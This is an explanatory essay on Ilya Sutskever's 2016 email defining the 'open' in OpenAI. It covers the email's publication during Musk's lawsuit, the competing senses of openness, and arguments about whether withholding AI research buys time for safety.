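# Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email on what "open" means in OpenAI

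## The email and how it became public

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director of a new laboratory called OpenAI, sent his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman a two-paragraph email about how open the laboratory should be. He advised them to share less of their science as they came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name referred to who would benefit from AI once it existed, and did not oblige OpenAI to publish its research. Musk agreed in a one-word reply.

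OpenAI later became one of the largest AI companies, best known for ChatGPT, and stopped disclosing how its leading models work. Musk, by then a competitor, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding purpose. OpenAI published the email in response, as evidence that Musk had known from the start that the science might not stay public.

### The laboratory and the people

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015, three weeks before the exchange, as a non-profit research company that aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The nine technical staff were to be "strongly encouraged" to publish, which left some room for exceptions. Fortune (2015) reported the same day, without qualification, that any advances would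 be public.

Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, had come from Google to direct OpenAI's research. Brockman was chief technology officer, as he had been at the payments company Stripe. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

The fifth person on the thread, Demis Hassabis, did not belong to OpenAI. He was the head of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He had helped to found it in 2010, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Musk regarded DeepMind with something close to dread. Seven weeks after the exchange he told Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Sutskever reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis might create an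 "AGI dictatorship". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Tom's Hardware gives the phrase about dictatorship as Musk's own, but it comes from the email to him.)

### The exchange

The fullest public copy of the thread is in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints company emails from court records. Hassabis began with new year's wishes and congratulations on the landing of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which gave the thread its subject line, "congrats on the falcon 9". He then turned to interviews in which Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI had praised open-sourcing AI, which means releasing its code for anyone to use and change. Hassabis presumed Musk understood that this was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach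 was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world.

Hassabis linked to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) for the more obvious of these arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander had posted the essay six days after OpenAI's launch, in response to an interview in which Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work would "just be open source and useable by everyone". Alexander argued that publishing AI research lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace. Hassabis added that there were other important considerations, without naming them, and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

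Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman, apparently without comment. Sutskever answered, and Musk wrote back "Yup".

The time stamps on the four messages appear out of order because different mail programs recorded them in different time zones. Hassabis's message has a US Central stamp, and Musk's last reply is in universal time (UTC). The two in between show no zone, but only one US mainland zone fits each. Musk's forward, at 8:18, must be in Pacific time, since any zone further east would place it before the message he was forwarding. Sutskever's answer, at 11:06, must be in Central time, because Eastern time would place it before Hassabis's message, and Mountain or Pacific time would place it after Musk's reply. Other copies of Sutskever's email show 9:06, which is the same moment in Pacific time.

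| Message | Stamp in the trial copy | Converted to UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis writes to Musk | 10:12:32 AM CST | 16:12:32 |
| Musk forwards the message | 8:18 AM | 16:18 |
| Sutskever answers | 11:06 AM | 17:06 |
| Musk replies "Yup" | 17:11:18 -0000 | 17:11:18 |

Judging by the timestamps, the exchange took just under an hour on a Saturday morning. Sutskever answered about 48 minutes after Musk forwarded the message, and Musk agreed about five minutes later. The definition of "open" that a jury would hear roughly a decade later therefore comes from a quick reply, though Sutskever may well have already held that view.

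The trial copy ends with Musk's reply. It includes no response from Altman or Brockman and no reply to Hassabis. Sutskever did not supply the counter-arguments to the essay that Hassabis had asked for. He restated the concern it raised and then discussed what OpenAI should do.

### The email clause by clause

Sutskever's opening paragraph summarizes Alexander's essay, which he described as "concerned with a hard takeoff scenario". A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to vastly superhuman AI so fast that others have no time to respond. In Alexander's example, a program is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. With slower progress, governments and rival developers could see a dangerous system coming and act.

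Sutskever summarized the essay in one sentence. If a hard takeoff happens and unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, then OpenAI, by releasing all its work, would help an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to create a dangerous system that would go through a hard takeoff. This description is narrower than Alexander's, in which the danger comes from anyone who wants to finish first and does not worry about safety, even if that person is merely careless.

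In the next paragraph, Sutskever advised that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". "AI" here has to mean something close to what people now call AGI, because the AI software of 2016 already existed. In an email to Musk the following month, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever used the word in the same way. He wrote that solving "concepts" would not by itself give them AI, and that several problems still stood in the way of "full human level AI". OpenAI's founding announcement also discussed future systems that could match people on virtually every intellectual task.

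Sutskever gave no date for OpenAI to start becoming "less open" and no test for when AI would be close enough to justify the change. He also did not say how much less open it should become or who would decide.

Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name means that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but he did not say what the fruits were or how they would reach people. He added that "it's totally OK to not share the science". This definition allows OpenAI to withhold its science but does not commit it to doing so, so a reader who takes the email as a plan for secrecy has to rely on the earlier sentence about becoming less open. "The science" covers methods and results as well as code, so the permission extends well beyond the open-sourcing that Hassabis had complained about.

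In brackets at the end of the sentence, Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". This is the only reason for openness in the email, and critics of OpenAI have held it against the founders. Other messages from those weeks show how concerned the founders were about hiring. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had signed up. Musk wrote to the new staff the same day that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. OpenAI had little hope of outbidding its rivals. It first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000, and Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI could also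 offer freedom to publish, which was valuable to researchers because their reputations rest largely on published work.

It is unclear how the email's two paragraphs fit together. The summary of the essay is entirely conditional, and Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, but the advice and the definition are unconditional. They may follow from the summary, since a hard takeoff becomes a more pressing danger as AI comes nearer, which would be a reason for OpenAI to publish less. In that case, good evidence that AI would advance gradually should have weakened the case for secrecy. Alternatively, they may express a general view of what OpenAI owed the public, which the essay merely gave Sutskever an occasion to state. The speed of progress would then hardly matter. The order of the paragraphs favors the first reading, but Sutskever did not say that the second paragraph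 followed from the first. Musk's reply, "Yup", does not show which reading is right, since he could have been agreeing with any part of the email or all of it.

### Publication

The thread stayed private for eight years. On 29 February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging among other things that they had turned a venture for the public good into a closed-source business serving Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI first responded with a general denial. *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it* (Metz, 2024) reported that by 1 March the company had rejected the suit and suggested that Musk regretted no longer being part of OpenAI.

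On 5 March OpenAI (2024) published a post, "OpenAI and Elon Musk", that quoted several of Musk's old emails about money and control. OpenAI also claimed that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as support. Sutskever wrote the post with Altman, Brockman and two other founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, so everyone who had received Musk's forwarded email in 2016 put his name to the post. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, pointed out that it also returned Sutskever to public view. As a board member, he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and had then recanted.

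In the main text of the post, OpenAI shortened the email at both ends. The quotation starts with the advice to become less open, omitting the paragraph on hard takeoff, and stops at "share the science", where an ellipsis replaces the parenthetical about recruitment. The full email appeared in the fourth of the post's numbered notes, so OpenAI did not hide the rest. But someone who read only the main text would have seen a principle about the meaning of "open" without the safety argument that came before it or the remark that full openness was, for the time being, good for hiring.

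The cut affected press coverage. Metz and Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, published the next morning, also ended the quotation at "share the science", without an ellipsis, and did not mention hard takeoff. VentureBeat worked from the full emails. It printed the sentence, including the part in brackets, and listed Sutskever's concern about a hard takeoff among the five most revealing details in the material.

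Even in the full version, OpenAI had masked the name of the person who wrote the opening message, so readers in 2024 could not tell that the person challenging Musk about open-sourcing was the head of DeepMind. The name came out through the trial. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) had reported in January that a jury would hear the case from 27 April 2026. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to make admitted exhibits public by three o'clock each afternoon. The thread entered the record on 30 April as a defense exhibit, with Hassabis's name on it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk in person about the "yup", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, as *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported.

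Internal Tech Emails reprinted the unmasked thread on 22 August 2026. Hassabis was in the news again that month, having stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). With his name visible, readers can see that the warning about the dangers of openness came from the competitor Musk feared most, and some of OpenAI's founders may have discounted it for that reason. But Hassabis also had a reason to want OpenAI to stay open, because a rival that published everything would have given DeepMind its results for free. Whatever Sutskever thought of the warning's source, he took the argument seriously enough to restate it fairly and to recommend, within the hour, that OpenAI become less open in time.

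## What "open" can mean and what OpenAI promised

Hassabis had complained about open-sourcing, and Sutskever answered by defining "open" in terms of who benefits from AI. People use the word for at least six different things, and a developer can do some of them without the others.

### The senses of "open"

Open science means publishing methods and results in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Open source means releasing the code and, in the fuller sense, everything else needed to rebuild the system. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Open weights means letting people download these numbers, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Product access means letting people use the model through an app or a paid interface while keeping its workings private.

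The other two senses concern what happens to people rather than what a developer releases. Shared benefits means that people in general gain from AI, for example through use, money or services, no matter who owns the system. Shared control means that many people, not one company or person, have a say in how AI is built and used.

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot and keeps its workings secret. Anyone with an internet connection can use it, but the company can start charging for it, change its behavior or withdraw it. If the company instead releases the model's weights but not the details of its training, people can run and modify their own copies, and the company cannot take them back. Researchers still cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and the company alone decides what the next one will be like.

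Suppose a company publishes a method that costs so much to run that only one other rich company can use it. The science is fully open, yet most people may get nothing from it. Sutskever described a similar situation in his email, in which the person who gains from publication is the one with an enormous amount of hardware.

| Sense of "open" | Free chatbot, secret workings | Downloadable weights, no training details | Published method only a rich company can afford |
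|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | No | No | Yes |
| Open source | No | Not in the fuller sense | Only if the code is out too |
| Open weights | No | Yes | No |
| Product access | Yes | For those with hardware, or through a host | Only if the rich company offers it |
| Shared benefits | While the owner allows it | In part | Up to the rich company |
| Shared control | No | Over copies, not over the next model | No |

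Sutskever's definition requires only that the benefits be shared. Under it, the secret chatbot can count as open and the published method may not, which is roughly the reverse of how most programmers use the word. He explicitly gave up open science. That also means giving up open source in the fuller sense, because releasing everything needed to rebuild a system would reveal the science. He did not mention weights or product access, and a company could satisfy his definition without either, for example by giving away medicines that a private AI had discovered.

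Shared control is also missing, and Musk cared about it a great deal. In April 2016, less than four months after his "Yup", he answered a question from The New York Times by writing that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". That, he added, was why they had created OpenAI. Fortune (2025) described open-sourcing as the means to this end: OpenAI would give its technology away so that no single company could control it. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Verified First Amended Complaint*, made the same connection when they alleged that the laboratory was supposed to "decentralize its technology by making it open source". (Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had joined Musk's lawsuit.)

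Sutskever's definition says everyone should benefit from AI, but it drops sharing the science as the means and names no other. A company that owned the only AGI would meet it by sharing the benefits with everyone. Sutskever probably would not have welcomed that outcome, because in September 2017 he and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". But they raised that concern in an argument over who should run the company, not over what it should publish.

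### The founding texts and their revisions

Altman had qualified the promise of openness before OpenAI existed. On 24 June 2015 he proposed to Musk a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation, with five people deciding the hard cases. He wrote that they would have an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied "Agree on all". On 20 November Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk objected to other parts of that plan, including its ties to Y Combinator, but not to this one.

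So Musk had accepted selective release six months before he wrote "Yup". *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) quotes the June email's lines about individual empowerment and about who would own the technology. It does not quote the line about open-sourcing, although it attaches the email as an exhibit.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the non-profit, dates from 8 December 2015. In it, the founders stated that the resulting technology "will benefit the public". They made a weaker commitment to openness, saying that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology", and only "when applicable". The founders therefore ranked benefits above openness, as Sutskever did 25 days later. The certificate still required OpenAI to try to open source its technology, whereas Sutskever called it "totally OK" not to share. Nobody defined "applicable", so a lawyer could argue that it excludes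 only dangerous releases, or that it also excludes those that would cost the laboratory money.

In its launch post of 11 December, OpenAI encouraged researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code". Its firmest commitment was that any patents would be "shared with the world". The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", a phrase that could mean product access, shared benefits or shared control. They gave no hint that OpenAI might later publish less.

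Brockman came closest to restating Sutskever's email in March 2016, when a fact-checker from Wired magazine sent him questions. He showed Musk a draft answer saying that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied "Sounds good". Brockman's version is narrower than Sutskever's because danger is the only example he gave for holding something back, and "immediately" suggests a delay rather than permanent secrecy. But he promised much more about benefits, writing that OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", while Sutskever had said only that everyone should benefit.

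OpenAI made the warning official in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and gave no commercial reason in that sentence. Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter that month and asked for his comments, according to Musk's complaint. In the draft, OpenAI also committed to avoiding uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", which restored some of the concern about control that Sutskever's definition had left out.

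OpenAI later rewrote the purpose clause of its certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the company's restructuring plans, quotes the newer charitable purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", words that do not appear in the 2015 text. According to reporting on the closing arguments at the 2026 trial, OpenAI removed the open-source clause in 2022 because of competition. A secondhand account of courtroom argument is weaker evidence than the amended certificate, and the date in particular needs checking against it. If the account is right, OpenAI gave up the aim of open-sourcing for a different reason from the one it gave in 2018, when it told the public to expect less publishing for the sake of safety.

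The day before jury selection began, Altman (2026) published a new statement of OpenAI's aims, *Our principles*. He treated access for everyone, "democratic processes" for key decisions and widely shared prosperity as separate goals, which correspond to product access, shared control and shared benefits. He promised to be open about any future change to the principles and the reasons for it, but did not promise to publish research or release weights. Euronews (2026) found that the text gave AGI less prominence than the Charter had, but kept the mission of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI's stated aims thus still include sharing the benefits of AI, which is the sense of "open" Sutskever wanted to keep, but no longer include sharing the research, which he was prepared to give up.

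### Musk v. Altman

Musk wrote his first complaint before OpenAI published the email. He claimed that the founders had made a "Founding Agreement", which he pieced together from their emails and the certificate. He alleged that this agreement required OpenAI to release its work as open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and barred it from ever hiding its technology "for proprietary commercial reasons". He believed that OpenAI had kept the design of its GPT-4 model secret mainly for commercial reasons.

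OpenAI's reply therefore answered only part of the claim. Musk's "Yup" is good evidence that he accepted some withholding of the science, but his complaint already allowed for that. Whether he also accepted secrecy for profit depends on whether Sutskever's advice rested on the danger of a hard takeoff or applied regardless of it. The Charter and Brockman's draft for Wired both tie withholding to danger, which suggests that the founders had only secrecy for safety in mind.

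Musk did not use the word consistently either. In his complaint, he applied a standard of open science to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He treated it fairly gently because OpenAI had published a detailed paper that let others build similar models, even though Microsoft had an exclusive license to it. But he also objected to the "paywall" around GPT-4, which concerns access to the product. And in September 2020 he had commented publicly that Microsoft's GPT-3 license seemed "like the opposite of open", although his complaint dates the breach to 2023.

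In August 2024 Musk took the case to federal court. By October 2025 he had dropped his remaining contract claim in favor of one for unjust enrichment, which alleged that OpenAI had unfairly profited from his gifts. He also alleged fraud and breach of charitable trust. The main question about "open" was now whether Musk had donated his money for a specific purpose that included open source. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that nobody had made a misrepresentation that Musk could sue over, that he had not justifiably relied on one, and that he had waited too long to sue.

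Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment on 15 January 2026. Musk said he had attached two terms to his donations, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she called the evidence unclear but wrote that these purposes were consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission. She left the question of whether the terms existed for trial. Her account of the founding, printed in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes the certificate's open-source clause without the words "when applicable", which were OpenAI's best protection in that clause.

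The same order contains evidence of secrecy for commercial reasons. In July 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. A year of exclusive sales is hard to describe as a safety measure. If the 2022 date is right, the certificate's open-source clause was also still in force. In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether the big donors knew of them. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that its leaders could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

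The most damaging evidence in the order, however, concerns the non-profit, not publishing. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the non-profit, Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit company within three months, "then it was a lie". The order contains no similar evidence that a founder privately planned to abandon open source while assuring Musk of the opposite. Sutskever told Musk the plan for openness by email, and Musk agreed.

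At the trial OpenAI's lawyer confronted Musk with that email. Musk also faced questions about Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, whose leading models were closed. When seeking an injunction, his side had told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) that he founded xAI to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI". Asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models for distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, he answered "Partly" and called it a general practice among AI companies. These answers weakened Musk's standing as a champion of openness, but they don't affect what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015.

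The jury never reached that question. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). Their verdict was advisory, AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* notes, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

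A time limit like this generally runs from when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, the facts behind the claim. Jurors can decide that someone had those facts years ago without deciding whether they amount to a broken promise. A reporter who covered the case told PBS that the judge had sent the issue to trial because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when. OpenAI's lawyers had argued for limits of two or three years, depending on the claim. Even the longer limit, counted back from August 2024, reaches only to August 2021, and Musk had made his "opposite of open" comment almost a year before that. The comment helps him show that he always considered openness part of the bargain, but it also suggests that by 2020 he already thought OpenAI had broken that bargain.

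Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether he had filed the appeal, and no ruling had been reported. (xAI's appeal over trade secrets is a different case.) Even if Musk won, the appeals court would probably deal first with the timing, and a new trial would have to take up the meaning of "open".

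### The charge of misleading recruits and the public

The other dispute about the email is whether OpenAI misled people who never saw it. Critics conclude from Sutskever's parenthetical remark about recruitment that OpenAI attracted researchers and goodwill by publicly promising openness while its research director expected that openness to end.

Other emails support part of this charge. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the launch message mostly had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote more bluntly on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Altman then told a journalist that OpenAI's work would be open source, with no conditions. A researcher who turned down a much larger salary for the freedom to publish would have wanted to know how long Sutskever expected that freedom to last.

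OpenAI's defenders can reply that the founding texts were hedged. The certificate was, but few recruits are likely to have studied a Delaware filing. The launch post was hedged only slightly. It said OpenAI would strongly encourage publication, which would lead a reader to expect occasional exceptions, not a gradual end to the practice. Defenders can also reply that Musk knew, since he had agreed to selective release in June 2015, to Sutskever's email the following January, and to Brockman's draft that March. This is a strong answer to Musk's claim that Altman deceived him about openness, but it doesn't apply to the recruits and the public, who were not on those emails.

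There is better evidence that the founders did not mean to hide the plan. Altman's proposal of November 2015 would have mentioned the board's power over dangerous releases in the researchers' employment contracts, though it is not clear that OpenAI adopted it. Brockman told Wired within three months of Sutskever's email that sharing might not last, and OpenAI said so publicly in its 2018 Charter. By Musk's own account, OpenAI released the code and the trained model for its first GPT, eventually the full GPT-2, and a detailed paper on GPT-3, and did not break its promise until 2023. By that account, someone who joined in early 2016 in order to publish had about seven years of openness.

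The charge holds up only on motive. Brockman's draft for Wired presented sharing as the action most likely to benefit the world, and the launch post made a similar case. The only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything was that it helped with hiring. The founders may well have believed both reasons, but they gave the public only the one about benefiting the world.

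## The argument for withholding the science

Sutskever gave his co-founders a conclusion but only part of his reasoning. He took his account of the danger from Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay, which drew on the work of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studies the risks of superhuman AI. Bostrom later published a much fuller analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), and thanked Hassabis, among others, for comments. Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code and publishing freely about methods and ideas, which combines open source and open science.

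The case for withholding science has five premises:

1. A hard takeoff, the sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI, may happen.
2. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.
3. Published science is what a reckless developer with enough hardware lacks.
4. Withholding it buys useful time.
5. Developers can tell when to stop sharing.

In his email, Sutskever stated the first two as conditions and implied the third. He assumed the last two when he advised OpenAI to become less open later.

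Alexander presented the argument as a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he wins any fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair in his favor. But if Dr. Good publishes his work before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on.

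### Whether AI could jump

Alexander took a hard takeoff seriously because he thought evolution had already produced one. By his account, it took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, and only tens of thousands more from spears to nuclear weapons. On a rough scale of intelligence where modern humans score 100, he put cows at 90 and chimpanzees at 99, so almost all the differences that matter fall within the last few points. A developer who had worked out the principles of a cow's intelligence might then need only to simulate more neurons.

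The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would already need more computing power than most institutions have and would use it fairly efficiently, so neither its computing power nor its efficiency could grow explosively. The need to acquire knowledge by interacting with the world would also limit its progress. Efficiency has turned out to have more room to improve than Hibbard's argument suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If such gains continue past human level, hardware that developers already own could support a large jump in capability.

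Part of Alexander's illustration has since come true. In it, a program goes from a cow's intellect to superhuman ability in a month and also proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later.

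The model behind this proof followed years of measurable progress, rather than a jump from a cow's intelligence within a month. On the general index of AI ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Progress in mathematics was visible too. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant points lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Computational Complexity's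 *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted.

AI reached Alexander's milestone through stages that outsiders could follow, and nobody has started on the ring around the sun. This is evidence against the idea that AI must go from animal to superhuman ability all at once. It is much weaker evidence about later jumps, especially once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Outsiders also didn't see everything. Claude's August result came from an unreleased model, and the proof came only about three months after the failed attempt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge described the timing of his announcement as "subject to a constraint to respect" that he had discussed with Anthropic's leaders.

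### What safety costs in a race

Bostrom's main worry about open science depends only on a close race at the end, in which the leader has to choose between being careful and being first. It applies even if the jump is slower than the one Alexander describes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer is 12 months ahead and that a method for making its system safe takes 6 months. The leader can do the safety work and still finish 6 months before anyone else. If the leader publishes its research and its lead shrinks to 3 months, a rival that skips the safety work will finish 3 months before it. The leader can't necessarily avoid this by starting the safety work sooner, because some of that work may depend on the details of a nearly finished system. Bostrom added that safety may reduce performance as well as take time. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe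 one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without being overtaken.

Publication also increases the number of close rivals, and one reckless developer is enough to produce an unsafe AI. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work (again an invented number). The chance that at least one skips it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with two rivals and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with twenty.

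The best objection is that openness may also shorten the safety work. If publishing cut the leader's advantage to 3 months but outside help cut the safety work to 2, the leader could still finish first. Bostrom took this seriously. He thought developers get less objective feedback on safety than on performance, so they could fool themselves about it more easily, and safety research might therefore gain more from outside criticism. But outsiders would speed up the rest of AI research as well, and safety researchers already share much of their work, so further openness would help them less. He judged that a closer race would on balance be bad for safety. Developers could get some of the outside help without publishing everything.

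This argument was awkward for OpenAI because it was not the leader in 2016. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to take its time if it came close to something dangerous. OpenAI removed that lead by becoming a credible competitor, and sharing its results made it easier for more competitors to emerge. Secrecy could have prevented those additional competitors, but OpenAI would still have been racing DeepMind.

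### What a reckless developer lacks

Bostrom offered a model, which he called too simple to be realistic, of how much a lone researcher gains from shared ideas. In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas. In the time available, a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one, and a large group has a higher probability *q*. Both need all the ideas, so the group is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

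As a hypothetical example, if a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a group of ten has about a 65% chance. If five ideas are missing, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If someone publishes four of the five, the group is only about 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. Publication therefore helps those who are furthest behind the most, provided that what they lack is ideas.

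Viktoriya Krakovna pointed out in *Clopen AI* (2016) that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on the settings and the hardware. She considered papers much less dangerous than code, and thought releasing everything needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe.

A developer can also use distillation to acquire a rival's abilities without learning its methods. In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Musk admitted at the 2026 trial that xAI had partly done the same. Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use to make smaller versions of their own models.

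To the extent that rivals catch up through distillation, keeping the science secret does little to stop them, because distillation uses a model's answers, which a company gives away whenever it lets people use the model. The company could prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but then far fewer people would benefit from it, and Sutskever used "open" to mean that people should benefit from AI. Still, distillation mainly helps developers catch up with a stronger model. A reckless developer who wanted to reach superhuman AI first would need to know how to surpass the model it had copied, and the unpublished methods would still matter for that.

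The reckless developer may not need overwhelming hardware either, at least to follow the leading developers. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power as training GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If Moonshot relied on distillation, some of the savings came from work that American companies had already paid for.

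### How much time secrecy buys

Nobody can observe how fast rivals would move if the leading companies published everything. The closest available measure is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones.

The estimates come mainly from Epoch AI and two government bodies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

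| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
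| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about 2 months old, but CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, estimated a lag of 8 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

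A lead of 4 to 10 months is about the size of the 6-month safety delay in the race example. But the developers of closed models also compete with one another. On Epoch's index in May 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark, closed models from four different American companies, scored within about 3 points of one another, while the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. Secrecy has not given any of these companies the comfortable lead that Bostrom's careful developer would need, and a company that paused for 6 months would probably fall behind the others.

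The lag may be more useful to defenders. AISI treats it as a period in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Even a few months' delay in copying them gives hospitals, banks and software companies a chance to prepare.

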